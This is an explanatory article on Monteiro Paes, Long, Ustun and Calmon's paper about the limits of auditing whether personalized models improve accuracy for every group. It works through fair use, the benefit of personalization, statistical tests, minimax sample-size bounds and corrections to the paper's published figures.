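# On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction, by Monteiro Paes, Long, Ustun and Calmon

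## What a personalized model promises each group

*On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (2022) is a machine learning paper by Lucas Monteiro Paes, Carol Xuan Long, Berk Ustun and Flavio Calmon, presented at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It is about when anyone can verify that a model using personal characteristics, such as sex, age group or HIV status, predicts more accurately for every group that discloses them. Its best-known result is that, without further assumptions about the data, one record for every person on Earth would not be enough to verify a model that uses 19 yes-or-no characteristics. The limits in the title are limits on what an auditor can know about a model, whether the model is good or bad. Monteiro Paes, Long and Calmon wrote the paper at Harvard, and Ustun at the University of California, San Diego.

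The practice they question is common in medicine. Developers add personal characteristics to a model because doing so raises its average accuracy, often for sound reasons. As Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, men and women show different patterns of heart disease, and models of cardiovascular risk often improve when they include sex. Some of the characteristics are sensitive. SAPS II, a severity score for intensive care, includes whether a patient has AIDS, and the Denver HIV Risk Score includes sexual practices. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, attribute the habit to a belief that such information can only help. But ordinary training minimizes errors over the whole population, so a large group's gain can outweigh a small group's loss, and real models do show such losses. Clinicians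 have begun to reconsider some of these inputs. The 2024 European guidelines on atrial fibrillation, for instance, recommended a version of a standard stroke score that omits sex, according to *Stroke risk of females versus males in asian patients with atrial fibrillation* (2025).

### Models, groups and gains

UTICalc, a working calculator described by Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, illustrates these terms. It estimates the probability that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. Children that young cannot give a urine sample on demand, so getting one quickly means inserting a catheter, which UTICalc recommends when the probability is at least 2%. The 2018 version had five yes-or-no inputs: whether the fever was above 39°C, whether it had another apparent source, age (under 12 months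 or not), race (Black or not) and sex (circumcised boy or any other child).

Group attributes are personal characteristics, such as age, race and sex, that a model may take as inputs. A group is everyone who shares the same combination of these attributes. Three yes-or-no attributes make eight groups, and in general k of them make d = 2^k. Ten make 1,024 groups and nineteen make 524,288. An attribute with three possible values, such as a tumor type, triples the count. The number of patients on file does not grow with the number of groups, so the average group gets smaller and harder to audit.

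A personalized model, written hₚ, uses the group attributes along with the other features. The generic model, h₀, is the comparison: the developer trains it in the same way but leaves the group attributes out. For UTICalc that would mean a calculator fitted on the two fever questions alone. (The 2022 version, from which the developers removed race, is not a generic model in this sense, since it keeps age and sex and adds two new inputs.)

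The error rate of a model h in a group g is the share of the group for whom its yes-or-no prediction is wrong:

R(h, g) = Pr(prediction of h ≠ actual outcome | group g)

A group's gain is the generic model's error rate on that group minus the personalized model's, R(h₀, g) − R(hₚ, g). If the generic model errs for 20% of a group and the personalized model for 15%, the group gains 5 percentage points. A negative gain means the group would have received better predictions by withholding its personal data. These error rates are probabilities over the whole population the patients come from, so an auditor, who has only a sample, has to estimate them.

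### Fair use

People who disclose personal information to a model expect better predictions in return. Monteiro Paes and colleagues express this expectation as two conditions, which they together call the fair use of group attributes. Suriyakumar and colleagues earlier explained the name by analogy with copyright law, where fair use defines when someone may use protected material without the owner's permission.

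Rationality requires that a group does no worse under the personalized model than under the generic one:

R(hₚ, g) ≤ R(h₀, g) for every group g

Envy-freeness requires that a group does no worse with its own predictions than it would if the model treated its members as some other group g′. With hₚ(x, g′) for the prediction that a person with features x receives when the entry for group reads g′, the condition is:

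Pr(hₚ(x, g) ≠ y | group g) ≤ Pr(hₚ(x, g′) ≠ y | group g), for all g and g′

Rationality compares answering a questionnaire's personal questions truthfully with leaving them blank, and envy-freeness compares it with answering them falsely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the generic model errs for 20% of women over 60, while the personalized model errs for 18% of them but would err for only 15% if they ticked "male". Rationality holds but envy-freeness fails, so a well-informed woman over 60 has a reason to lie. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that when both conditions hold, truthful reporting gives each person the lowest expected error.

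Envy-freeness came into machine learning from the economics of fair division. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) required that no group would receive more favorable decisions, such as loans or bail, if it presented itself as another group. The two conditions used here come from *Fairness without Harm*, in which Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) measured a group's preference by its error rate and added the comparison with a model that ignores group membership. They studied decoupled classifiers, where each group has a separate model trained only on that group's data. Suriyakumar and colleagues then applied the conditions to any model that takes group attributes as inputs. Both conditions are still used for decoupled models, for example in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025).

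Monteiro Paes and colleagues study only rationality because they consider it the minimum requirement for a model that uses personal characteristics. Rationality also takes fewer comparisons to check. With eight groups, it requires eight comparisons with the generic model, while envy-freeness requires 56 comparisons between ordered pairs of groups.

Both conditions apply to groups as a whole. Ustun and colleagues describe them as ensuring that a majority of each group would choose its assigned model, but a lower error rate only describes an average. Suppose the two models disagree about ten of a group's 100 members, and the personalized model is right about six of those ten and the generic model about four. Personalization raises the group's accuracy by 2 percentage points, but four people get a wrong answer where the generic model would have been right. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the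 same gap between a group's preference and its members' preferences. Still, a patient who knows her group and nothing else about which cases the models get wrong has good reason to rely on the group's error rate.

### The benefit of personalization

The benefit of personalization, or BoP, is the smallest group gain over all groups:

BoP = min over g of (R(h₀, g) − R(hₚ, g))

A BoP of zero or more means rationality holds for every group, and a negative BoP means at least one group is worse off with the personalized model. The BoP does not depend on group size, so a loss among 1% of patients lowers it as much as the same loss among half of them.

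Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will go into remission. The generic model uses data already in the patient's electronic health record. The personalized model also needs the tumor type (A, B or C), which can only be found through an invasive procedure such as a biopsy. The paper gives no figures for this example, so those in the table are invented.

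| Tumor type | Share of patients | Generic model's error rate | Personalized model's error rate | Group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 15% | +5 points |
| B | 20% | 18% | 21% | −3 points |
| C | 30% | 25% | 21% | +4 points |
| All patients | 100% | 21.1% | 18.0% | +3.1 points |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would adopt the personalized model, but the BoP is −3 points, the value for type B.

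Only the biopsy reveals a patient's tumor type, so she cannot look up the gain for her group before deciding whether to have it. If the tumor is type B, she has undergone the procedure for a worse prediction than her existing record would have given her. Monteiro Paes and colleagues extend the point to a blood draw that establishes HIV status and to questions about substance use, where the burden is the disclosure itself. They argue that in such cases the prediction should improve whatever the answer is, or the patient should at least be told that it may not.

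A patient could reasonably reject this standard as too strict. If she knows that half of all patients have type A and 30% have type C, she can expect to gain 3.1 points on average, or 3.7 if her clinic uses the generic model for type B patients. That may well be enough to justify a cheap blood test. The minimum gain makes most sense as a standard when collecting the attribute is painful or risky, or when nobody knows how common each group is. When people already know the attribute, such as their age, each person's own group's gain is what matters to her, and the BoP is useful mainly to the auditor, who is responsible for all the groups.

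A positive BoP may also be too small to matter. Half a percentage point of accuracy hardly justifies a biopsy, so an audit needs a threshold gain, ε, the smallest improvement it must be able to confirm for every group. The definition of BoP also works with measures other than error rates, and Cornelis and colleagues apply it to numerical predictions and to the quality of the explanations that accompany a prediction.

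### No harm, as against equal performance

Much research on fairness in machine learning aims at parity, meaning that a model performs equally well for different groups. The BoP compares two models' performance for the same group and ignores gaps between groups. Cornelis and colleagues call this a relaxed, weaker notion of fairness, but neither standard implies the other. In the tumor example, a model with an error rate of 25% for all three types would satisfy parity, but its BoP would be −7 points because the error rate for type B would rise from 18% to 25%. Error rates of 15%, 17% and 21% for types A, B and C would give a BoP of +1 point but leave a gap of 6 points between types A and C.

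Monteiro Paes and colleagues accept parity as a suitable aim in lending and hiring. For medicine, they appeal to the biomedical ethics principles of beneficence (the duty to do one's best for the patient) and non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm). Equalizing performance can conflict with both. In an example by Ustun and colleagues, two groups of nearly equal size have opposite relations between symptoms and disease. A separate model for each group has an error rate of 33%. A single model that ignores group membership fits the slightly larger group and has an error rate of about 67% for the other. Requiring that model to be equally accurate for both groups gives each an error rate of 50%.

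Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of result levelling down. They imagine a system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its operators first relabel Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. When further relabelling of this kind would reduce accuracy unacceptably, they can still narrow the gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patient. Jobs are different, because hiring one applicant means turning away another. Mittelstadt and colleagues still see a use for parity measures as a warning that a system may be harming some group.

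The BoP fits non-maleficence better than beneficence. A BoP of +1 point shows that no group does worse than under the generic model, but a different model might have given every group a gain of 10 points.

### What the measure leaves out

The BoP compares a group's results under two models, so it can be positive even when both models perform badly for that group. If the generic model errs for 40% of a group and the personalized model for 39%, the group's BoP is one percentage point, even if the error rate for everyone else is 10%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this and present the BoP as a complement to the usual fairness measures. They also assume that developers train both models in good faith, with neither built to underperform on a particular group. A developer who violated this assumption could inflate the BoP by training a poor generic model.

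An error rate also counts a missed illness and a false alarm equally. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained the same kind of neural network with and without race on emergency visits to a Boston hospital. With race included, accuracy for Black patients rose slightly, from 78.6% to 78.8%, but sensitivity, the share of admitted patients whom the model had flagged for admission, fell from 53.5% to 43.2%. Most of the Black patients went home, so a modest drop in the rate of false alarms outweighed the extra missed admissions. Asian patients had the largest loss in accuracy, 0.3 points, but if the BoP is measured by missed admissions, it is about −10 points because of the loss for Black patients. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' definition and results also hold for false negative and false positive rates,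 but the auditor has to choose the right rate beforehand.

Better predictions may not change what happens to patients, either. Anderson and colleagues compared the 2018 and 2022 versions of UTICalc and found that the newer one came significantly closer to detecting infections equally well in Black and nonblack children. They then estimated the expected value of the decisions each version would lead to, weighing the likely consequences of catheters, antibiotics and untreated infections and using dollar costs as a rough measure of how good or bad each outcome was. That value was almost the same under both versions, and the gap between Black and nonblack children did not change significantly.

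## Measuring who gains and who loses

An auditor can estimate group gains with one extra model and a set of fresh records. The procedure Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe comes down to four steps:

1. Train the personalized and generic models on the same records, with the same type of model and the same settings.
2. Run both models on the auditing dataset.
3. Calculate each group's gain.
4. Report the gain for every group, along with the smallest gain, which is the estimated BoP.

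The comparison must use records that neither model was trained on. A model fits some of the noise in its training data, so its training error underestimates its error on new data. The personalized model has more inputs it can use to fit noise, so a comparison on the training data tends to favor it.

### Eight groups in the income data

The paper's worked example uses the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a standard dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Both models are logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs into a score and convert it to a probability. The personalized model also receives sex, race (white or nonwhite) and immigration status (resident or nonresident).

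| Group | Auditing records | Generic model's error rate | Personalized model's error rate | Gain in audit (points) | Gain in training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White resident men | 1,158 | 22.1% | 19.3% | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Nonwhite resident men | 667 | 21.6% | 24.4% | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| White resident women | 399 | 15.3% | 16.0% | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Nonwhite resident women | 248 | 19.4% | 20.6% | −1.2 | +1.1 |
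| Label unclear | 14,939 | 21.5% | 21.1% | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Label unclear | 5,072 | 14.7% | 15.0% | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Label unclear | 1,292 | 20.2% | 20.7% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Label unclear | 945 | 10.3% | 10.7% | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Everyone | 24,720 | 19.5% | 19.3% | +0.2 | +0.1 |

In the published table, the labels for white nonresident women and white nonresident men each appear twice, and the labels for their nonwhite counterparts are missing, so only the resident groups can be identified reliably. The table's training and auditing records also add up to 49,440, but the dataset has only 48,842. If some people appear in both sets, the audit is not fully independent of the training.

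Overall error falls by 0.2 points, but six of the eight groups lose accuracy, and the estimated BoP is −2.8 points. The two groups that gain make up 65% of the records. Multiplying each group's gain by its size gives roughly 90 fewer mistakes among those two groups and 50 more among the other six.

The personalized model made three fewer mistakes than the generic one among 265 nonwhite resident women in the training data, a gain of 1.1 percentage points. It made three more mistakes than the generic one among 248 such women in the auditing data, a loss of 1.2 points.

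### Why extra information can hurt a group

A model can do worse for a group after it is given more information about that group. Suriyakumar and colleagues trace many such losses to the usual practice of giving each group attribute its own fixed term. The model then adds one amount to every woman's score and another to every young person's score, whatever their other characteristics, so it cannot represent an effect that depends on the combination of sex and age.

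Monteiro Paes et al. illustrate this with 101 imaginary patients, known only by age and sex. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have the disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. The generic model doesn't use age or sex, so it cannot tell the patients apart. It predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 mistakes.

Now let the personalized model give older men a score of b, add y for being young and f for being female, and predict disease when the total is above zero. To be right about the first three groups below, it needs:

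- older men: b < 0
- young men: b + y > 0
- older women: b + f > 0

The first and third conditions mean that f is positive. A young woman's score, b + y + f, is therefore even higher than a young man's, and the model wrongly predicts disease for all 24 young women. Total mistakes fall from 50 to 24, but the error rate for young women rises from 0% to 100%. Any model of this form must get at least one of the four groups wrong, and the trained model gets young women wrong because they are the smallest group.

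A separate term for each combination of age and sex would remove all the mistakes. More generally, Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that no group loses on the training data if the personalized model does as well for each group as the best model of its type fitted to that group alone. Training a separate model for each group meets this condition, as long as the generic model is among the candidates for each group.

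That guarantee does not extend to new patients. A separate model for a small group has few records to learn from, so a gain on the training data may disappear when the model is used on new patients. A group can also lose when a developer chooses among candidate models by overall accuracy, or when the share of sick patients in the group changes after training.

### Losses in clinical models

To see how common such losses are, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models for six clinical tasks, such as diagnosing sleep apnea and predicting death in intensive care. They grouped patients by combinations of age and sex in five tasks, and of age and HIV status in the sixth. When they used logistic regression with one term per attribute and compared error rates, they found a statistically significant violation of fair use for at least one group in four of the six tasks.

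The tests used a 10% significance level, which is lenient when there are many groups. If a model has no effect on any of six groups, six separate tests at that level will produce at least one false alarm about 47% of the time. The four violations are a good reason to check clinical models, but they are less reliable as a count of how many do harm.

The sleep apnea data cover 1,152 patients. Adding age and sex lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Error fell by 11.3 points for women under 30, but rose by 2.6 points for women over 60 and 2.8 points for men under 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that these effects also appeared in the test data, where the personalized model's overall error was 1 point higher than the generic model's and the worst-off group's error rose by 9.6 points. But the dataset included only 49 men under 30, so the increase in their training error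 amounts to one or two patients. The test set was a fifth of the data, or about 230 patients divided among six groups.

Separate models for each group did not reliably solve the problem. For sleep apnea, they cut overall test error by 7 points, but one group's error rose by 7.8 points. In the intensive care data with HIV status, they cut overall error by 0.4 points, while one group's error rose by 23.3 points. In one of the two datasets on cardiogenic shock, a failure of the heart to supply the organs with blood, separate models eliminated the violations found with the standard model. No method of adding the attributes worked best for every task.

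Another model, which predicted death among 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury, showed a similar pattern. Including sex and race reduced overall error by 1.4 points but increased it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men recorded as neither Black nor white. The second group would have received more accurate predictions by reporting either of the other races, so the model also violated envy-freeness.

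Cornelis and colleagues carried out the same kind of audit on a neural network that predicts whether an intensive care stay will exceed three days. Adding age and race improved accuracy by 0.26 percentage points across 13,337 patients, but reduced it by 2.16 points for the 696 nonwhite patients aged 18 to 45, or about 15 fewer correct predictions. When the task was to predict the length of the stay instead, this group had the largest gain of the four age and race groups. An auditor therefore has to test the prediction that clinicians will use.

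### How uncertain is a group's gain?

Whether a loss of two or three points is real depends partly on how often the two models give different answers. Members of a group who get the same prediction from both models don't affect the group's gain. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one is right, so the gain is the share of members for whom only the personalized model is right minus the share for whom only the generic model is right.

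The disagreement rate, q, is the share of the group for whom the predictions differ. For a group with m auditing records, the standard error of the gain, meaning the typical size of its random error, is approximately:

standard error ≈ √(q / m)

The exact expression replaces q with q minus the square of the true gain, which makes little difference when the gain is small. The standard error halves if there are four times as many records or if the disagreement rate is one quarter as high.

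For the 667 nonwhite resident men in the income data, the personalized model's error rate was 2.8 points higher, which amounts to 19 more mistakes. The published table does not give their disagreement rate, and the two error rates show only that it lies between 2.8% and 46%. The next table therefore uses three possible rates. Its last column gives the probability of a loss at least this large if the personalized model were actually neither better nor worse for the group.

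| Disagreement rate | Only generic model right | Only personalized model right | Standard error (points) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 people | 7 people | 0.9 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 43 people | 24 people | 1.2 | 0.014 |
| 20% | 76 people | 57 people | 1.7 | 0.06 |

With eight groups, an auditor makes eight comparisons, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.6% here. At that threshold, the loss is statistically significant if the disagreement rate is 5%, but not if it is 10% or 20%. It is therefore unclear whether this loss, the most striking figure in the income example, is a real harm.

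At a disagreement rate of 10%, each of the other five losses is smaller than its standard error. The 2.8-point gain for white resident men would pass the corrected limit at that rate, because their group is larger. The audit therefore leaves it uncertain which groups this model harms.

The probabilities in the table come from an exact version of McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), it tests whether the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. The test suits this audit because both models make predictions for the same people. An auditor who treated the two error rates as coming from separate samples would get a standard error of 2.3 points for the 667 men, and could miss a real loss.

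Agreement between the models also affects the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), 500 test records give a power of only about 25%, while 2,000 give nearly 80%. The 500 records would be enough if the models agreed on 97.5% of them.

A bootstrap is more flexible than McNemar's test because it also works for other measures, such as how well predicted risks match actual outcomes. The auditor repeatedly draws m records at random from a group's own m records, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain each time. The spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. Each draw must keep both models' predictions for a person together so that the models are compared on the same people.

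### Why the smallest gain looks too small

The estimated BoP is also too low on average, even though each group's estimated gain is correct on average. The BoP is the smallest gain across groups, and the group with the smallest estimate tends to be one whose gain the sample understates. The bias grows with the number of groups and with the noise in each group's estimate.

Suppose that, in the income data, the models disagree on 10% of the people in every group and no group truly gains or loses. Under a normal approximation, the lowest of the eight estimates would still be −2.8 points or lower about 13% of the time.

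Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same kind of bias in measures of how much one model's performance varies between groups, such as the gap between the best and worst groups. They divided about 5,000 simulated people into between five and 150 groups, and all six measures they tried exaggerated the differences. An ordinary bootstrap did not fix this, because a bootstrap sample adds its own random variation to that already in the data. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and real differences between groups, its 95% intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value only 15% of the time. Lum and colleagues derived a correction that raised the figure to 95%, but it applies to the variance and not to a minimum.

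This bias matters for three large losses that Monteiro Paes and colleagues report in their supplement:

| Dataset | Prediction | Estimated BoP | Group with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, with eight group attributes | Income above $50,000 | −10 points | White, married American men with a high school diploma in private-sector tech support |
| HSLS, a US study of high school students | Math grade above the median | −11 points | One of 87 combinations of sex, race, parent's employment and family income |
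| COMPAS, criminal justice records | Reoffending within two years | −9 points | Asian men |

Monteiro Paes et al. kept only groups with more than 50 records in HSLS and more than 20 in COMPAS. They then drew 1,000 records with replacement from each group and treated the result as the true population. This gave them a known BoP for checking how often tests go wrong, which is a reasonable use of the method. But 1,000 draws from about 50 students contain no more information than the 50 students do, so if the original sample was unrepresentative, the enlarged one will be too.

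Sampling error alone could produce the figure for HSLS. With 87 groups of 50 people, a disagreement rate of 10% and no true gain or loss in any group, each estimated gain has a standard error of √(0.10/50), or about 4.5 points. The smallest of 87 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors below the mean, so the lowest estimated gain would average about −11 points.

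This is an illustration, not a reanalysis of the HSLS data. Many of the real groups may have more than 50 records, which would reduce the bias, and the actual disagreement rate could be higher or lower than 10%. For COMPAS, if the group of Asian men is close to the 20-record minimum, the same disagreement rate gives a standard error of 7 points, so chance could easily produce a loss of 9 points.

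An auditor can make this comparison with the real group sizes and disagreements. For each person on whom the models disagree, the auditor tosses a coin to decide which model to count as correct, then recalculates every group's gain and takes the smallest. Repeating this several thousand times gives the range of minimum gains to expect when personalization makes no difference to any group. An observed BoP well below that range is evidence of harm to at least one group. A BoP within the range doesn't rule harm out, since a real loss in a small group can easily look like chance.

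## How the number of groups limits what a test can show

If chance alone can produce a loss of 11 points among 87 groups, an auditor needs a test that distinguishes chance losses from real harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a limit on how well any test can do this.

### Two verdicts and two kinds of error

The auditor has to choose between two hypotheses about the BoP:

- H₀: BoP < 0, so at least one group loses accuracy
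- H₁: BoP ≥ ε, so every group gains at least ε

A test is any rule that turns the auditing dataset and the two models into one of these verdicts. The simplest rule accepts H₁ when the estimated BoP is above ε. A test errs when it approves a model that harms a group or rejects a model that benefits every group, and its average error is half the sum of these two error rates. Deciding by coin toss gives an average error of 50%. Approving every model without examining it gives the same average, because the error rate is 100% for harmful models and 0% for beneficial ones. As the lecture notes *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* point out, the larger of the two error rates is at least as high as their average, so a test with an average error of 40% is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two situations.

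Neither hypothesis covers a BoP between 0 and ε. Some gap is necessary because no finite dataset could reliably distinguish a tiny loss from a tiny gain. But the gap makes the test easier than a real audit, where the smallest gain may well be half a percentage point.

### One harmed group among many

No test can work if two situations require opposite verdicts but produce almost the same data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues construct such a pair in their proof. Each auditing record counts as +1 if only the personalized model is right about the person and −1 if only the generic model is right.

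In the harmless case, every record in every group is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so no group gains or loses. The harmful case differs in only one group, which is chosen at random and unknown to the auditor. In that group, a record is −1 with probability ½ + ε and +1 with probability ½ − ε.

(These two cases belong to a mirrored version of the test, which distinguishes no harm from a loss. Raising every group's gain by the same amount gives the original version and hardly changes the numbers when ε is small.)

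Suppose there are 1,024 groups with 1,000 records each, and ε is 1 percentage point. The harmed group should have about 510 records that favor the generic model, compared with 500 in each unharmed group. But the count in an unharmed group typically varies by about 16 in either direction, and the highest of the 1,023 unharmed counts will be around 550, so the harmed group does not stand out.

### From the hard case to a formula

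The proof measures how similar the two cases are by their total variation distance, TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any one event. "The test reports harm" is one such event, so a test can report harm at most TV more often in the harmful case than in the harmless one. It follows that:

false alarm rate + missed harm rate ≥ 1 − TV

The next step is to calculate TV. If z of a group's m records favor the generic model, those records are L times as probable when the group is the harmed one as when it is not:

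L = (1 + 2ε)^z × (1 − 2ε)^(m − z)

Any of the d groups could be the harmed one, so the corresponding ratio for the whole dataset is the mean of the d values of L. In the harmless case, this mean has expected value 1, and TV is half its expected distance from 1.

Average distances are awkward to calculate, but the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality guarantees that they are no larger than the square root of the average squared distance. Here the average squared distance is the variance of L divided by d, because the groups are independent. The average of L² is (1 + 4ε²)^m, which gives:

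TV ≤ (1 / 2√d) × √((1 + 4ε²)^m − 1)

Monteiro Paes and colleagues simplify this by dropping the factor of ½ and the −1, which makes the limit on TV less strict. Their published theorem is:

worst-case error ≥ 1 − (1/√d) × (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2)

This is a minimax bound, a limit on how well the best test can perform on the least favorable data. More groups raise the minimum error, and more records per group lower it.

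### One record for every person on Earth

With n = 8 billion records and ε = 1 percentage point, 18 attributes make d = 262,144 groups of about m = 30,500 people each. The term (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) is then about 447 and √d is 512, so the bound is 1 − 447/512, or 13%. A nineteenth attribute halves m. Because m is in the exponent, the term falls from 447 to 21, while √d rises to 724, raising the bound to 97%.

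The limit is much lower for medical datasets. With 50,000 records and the same ε, Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that the bound exceeds 50% once a model uses more than three yes-or-no attributes. They note that many algorithms used in medicine go beyond such limits.

Setting the bound to 50% and solving for m gives the minimum number of records per group:

m ≥ ln(d/4) / ln(1 + 4ε²)

The number of records needed per group grows only with the logarithm of d, the number of groups. With more unharmed groups, the worst result due to chance among them gets more extreme, but only slowly. The total number of records needed is d times as large, so it grows roughly as d log d. Since each new attribute doubles d, the total grows exponentially in k, the number of attributes. By this formula, five attributes require at least 166,000 records and ten require 14 million.

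Tests of whether one model performs equally well for every group have a similar problem. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that the data needed to check the worst-off group grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. For a weaker guarantee, the data needed grows only with about the square root of the number of groups.

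### Correcting the published bound

The best test's average error cannot be as high as 97%, because tossing a coin achieves 50%. The paper defines error as the average of the two error rates, but the proof in its supplement leaves out the ½ and bounds their sum. A sum of 97% is an average of 48.5%, so a test with 19 attributes is still almost worthless in the worst case. The correction matters more near the paper's cutoff of 50%, where the corrected average error is 25%, which is poor but much better than a coin toss.

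Cornelis and colleagues restore the missing factor and also tighten the bound. In the original construction, the harmed group loses 2ε of accuracy, since the two probabilities differ by that much. An audit with threshold ε has to detect a loss half as large. Using a loss of exactly ε replaces 4ε² with ε²:

average error ≥ ½ × [1 − (1 / 2√d) × √((1 + ε²)^m − 1)]

(One statement of this result in the paper's appendix still has 4ε², but the derivation below it and the paper's sample-size formula have ε².) The paper's bound also keeps the −1, so with no data it is exactly 50%, as it should be.

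For 8 billion records and ε = 1 point, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Yes-or-no attributes | Records per group | Published bound, on the sum of the error rates | Tightened bound, on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 122,070 | none | 6% |
| 17 | 61,035 | none | 49% |
| 18 | 30,517 | 13% | 50% |
| 19 | 15,258 | 97% | 50% |

Testing therefore fails with 17 or more attributes, two fewer than in the paper's headline result. The threshold also drops by two for other datasets, apart from small differences due to the −1. This is because detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many records per group, and removing two attributes makes each group four times as large.

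Cornelis and colleagues turn their bound into a formula for the smallest group size that could keep the average error at or below a chosen level v:

m ≥ ln(4d(1 − 2v)² + 1) / ln(1 + ε²)

If v is 25%, the numerator is simply ln(d + 1). The resulting minimums are:

| Attributes | Groups | Records per group, ε = 1 point | Total records, ε = 1 point | Total records, ε = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
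| 1 | 2 | 10,987 | 22,000 | 880 |
| 2 | 4 | 16,096 | 64,000 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 8 | 21,974 | 176,000 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 34,967 | 1.1 million | 45,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 69,328 | 71 million | 2.8 million |

With 50,000 records and a threshold of 1 point, only a model with a single attribute avoids the limit. The income audit, with three attributes and 24,720 records, passes the published bound if its groups are treated as equal in size, but it has far fewer than the 176,000 records in this table. Raising the threshold to 5 points reduces the requirement about 25-fold, but that helps an auditor only if a 5-point gain is the smallest that would justify collecting the data.

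### A rule of thumb that leaves out the threshold

As a simple rule for auditors, Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that each group should have more records than there are groups. (They reverse the rule in one sentence, writing that error becomes high when the records per group exceed the number of groups.) The rule cannot hold in general because it doesn't include ε, and in both formulas the required group size depends heavily on ε and only weakly on the number of groups.

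| Case | Groups | ε | Minimum per group: rule of thumb | Published bound | Tightened bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSLS, student grades | 87 | 10 points | 88 | 79 | 450 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 9 | 10 points | 10 | 21 | 232 |
| Three attributes | 8 | 1 point | 9 | 1,734 | 21,974 |

The rule roughly matches the published bound for HSLS, but it is too low by half for COMPAS and nearly 200 times too low for eight groups with a threshold of 1 point. It is also stricter than the paper's headline result, in which the bound is only 13% for 8 billion records and 18 attributes, even though there are far more groups than records per group.

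To check the rule, Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 100 simulated audits for each group size from their enlarged HSLS and COMPAS datasets and counted how often a threshold test was wrong. They report the results in the paper's supplement. The error rate changed sharply at about 87 records per group for HSLS and about 20 for COMPAS. Both figures are close to the published bound, and the COMPAS figure contradicts the rule of thumb. With nine records in each of the nine COMPAS groups, the test was wrong more than 60% of the time.

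This agreement is partly luck. The theoretical curves use ε = 10 points, while the experiments use a threshold of −15 points. Each experiment also has only one true BoP, so it measures one kind of mistake rather than the average of two. For a threshold of 10 points, the tightened bound would require 450 and 232 records per group, several times the group sizes at which the simulated audits improved.

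Another set of COMPAS results shows how much the test's error rate depends on the threshold. The true BoP was −9 points. With nine groups of 100 records each, the test was wrong 7% of the time when the threshold was −20 points, but 50% of the time when it was −10. The second test was much harder because its threshold was only 1 point from the true value.

### Estimating the smallest gain

An auditor may prefer to estimate the BoP and report how uncertain the estimate is. This avoids the assumption that the BoP is never between 0 and ε, but the number of groups still limits the result. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure the quality of an estimate by its mean squared error, the average squared difference from the true BoP. For the best possible estimator and the least favorable data, they state these limits:

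(ln d − ln 4) / 16m ≤ mean squared error ≤ (ln d + ln m + 2 + ln 2) / m

The lower limit comes from the same two cases as before. If we cannot tell from the data whether the BoP is zero or negative, no single estimate can be close to the truth in both cases. The upper limit comes from using the smallest observed gain as the estimate and calculating how much the observed error rates are likely to differ from the true ones. (The derivation in the supplement gives twice the printed upper limit, but this does not affect how the limit grows.) For a given group size, the worst-case squared error therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups.

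If δ is the largest mean squared error the auditor will accept, the lower limit leads to a condition on the number of attributes:

(k − 2) × 2^k ≤ 16nδ / ln 2

For 8 billion records and a typical error of 5 percentage points (δ = 0.05²), the right-hand side is about 462 million. The left-hand side is 369 million at k = 24 and 772 million at k = 25, so the correct maximum is 24 attributes, not the 25 given in the paper.

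That still looks much higher than the published limit of 18 attributes for testing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the gap an artifact of scale, because squaring numbers smaller than 1 makes them smaller. Most of the gap arises because the two limits require different precision. The test has to detect a difference of 1 point, and an estimate that is typically off by 5 points is of little use for that. If the estimate must also be accurate to 1 point, the maximum falls to 19 attributes. If the test only has to detect a difference of 5 points, its published limit rises to 22.

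### How far the worst case applies

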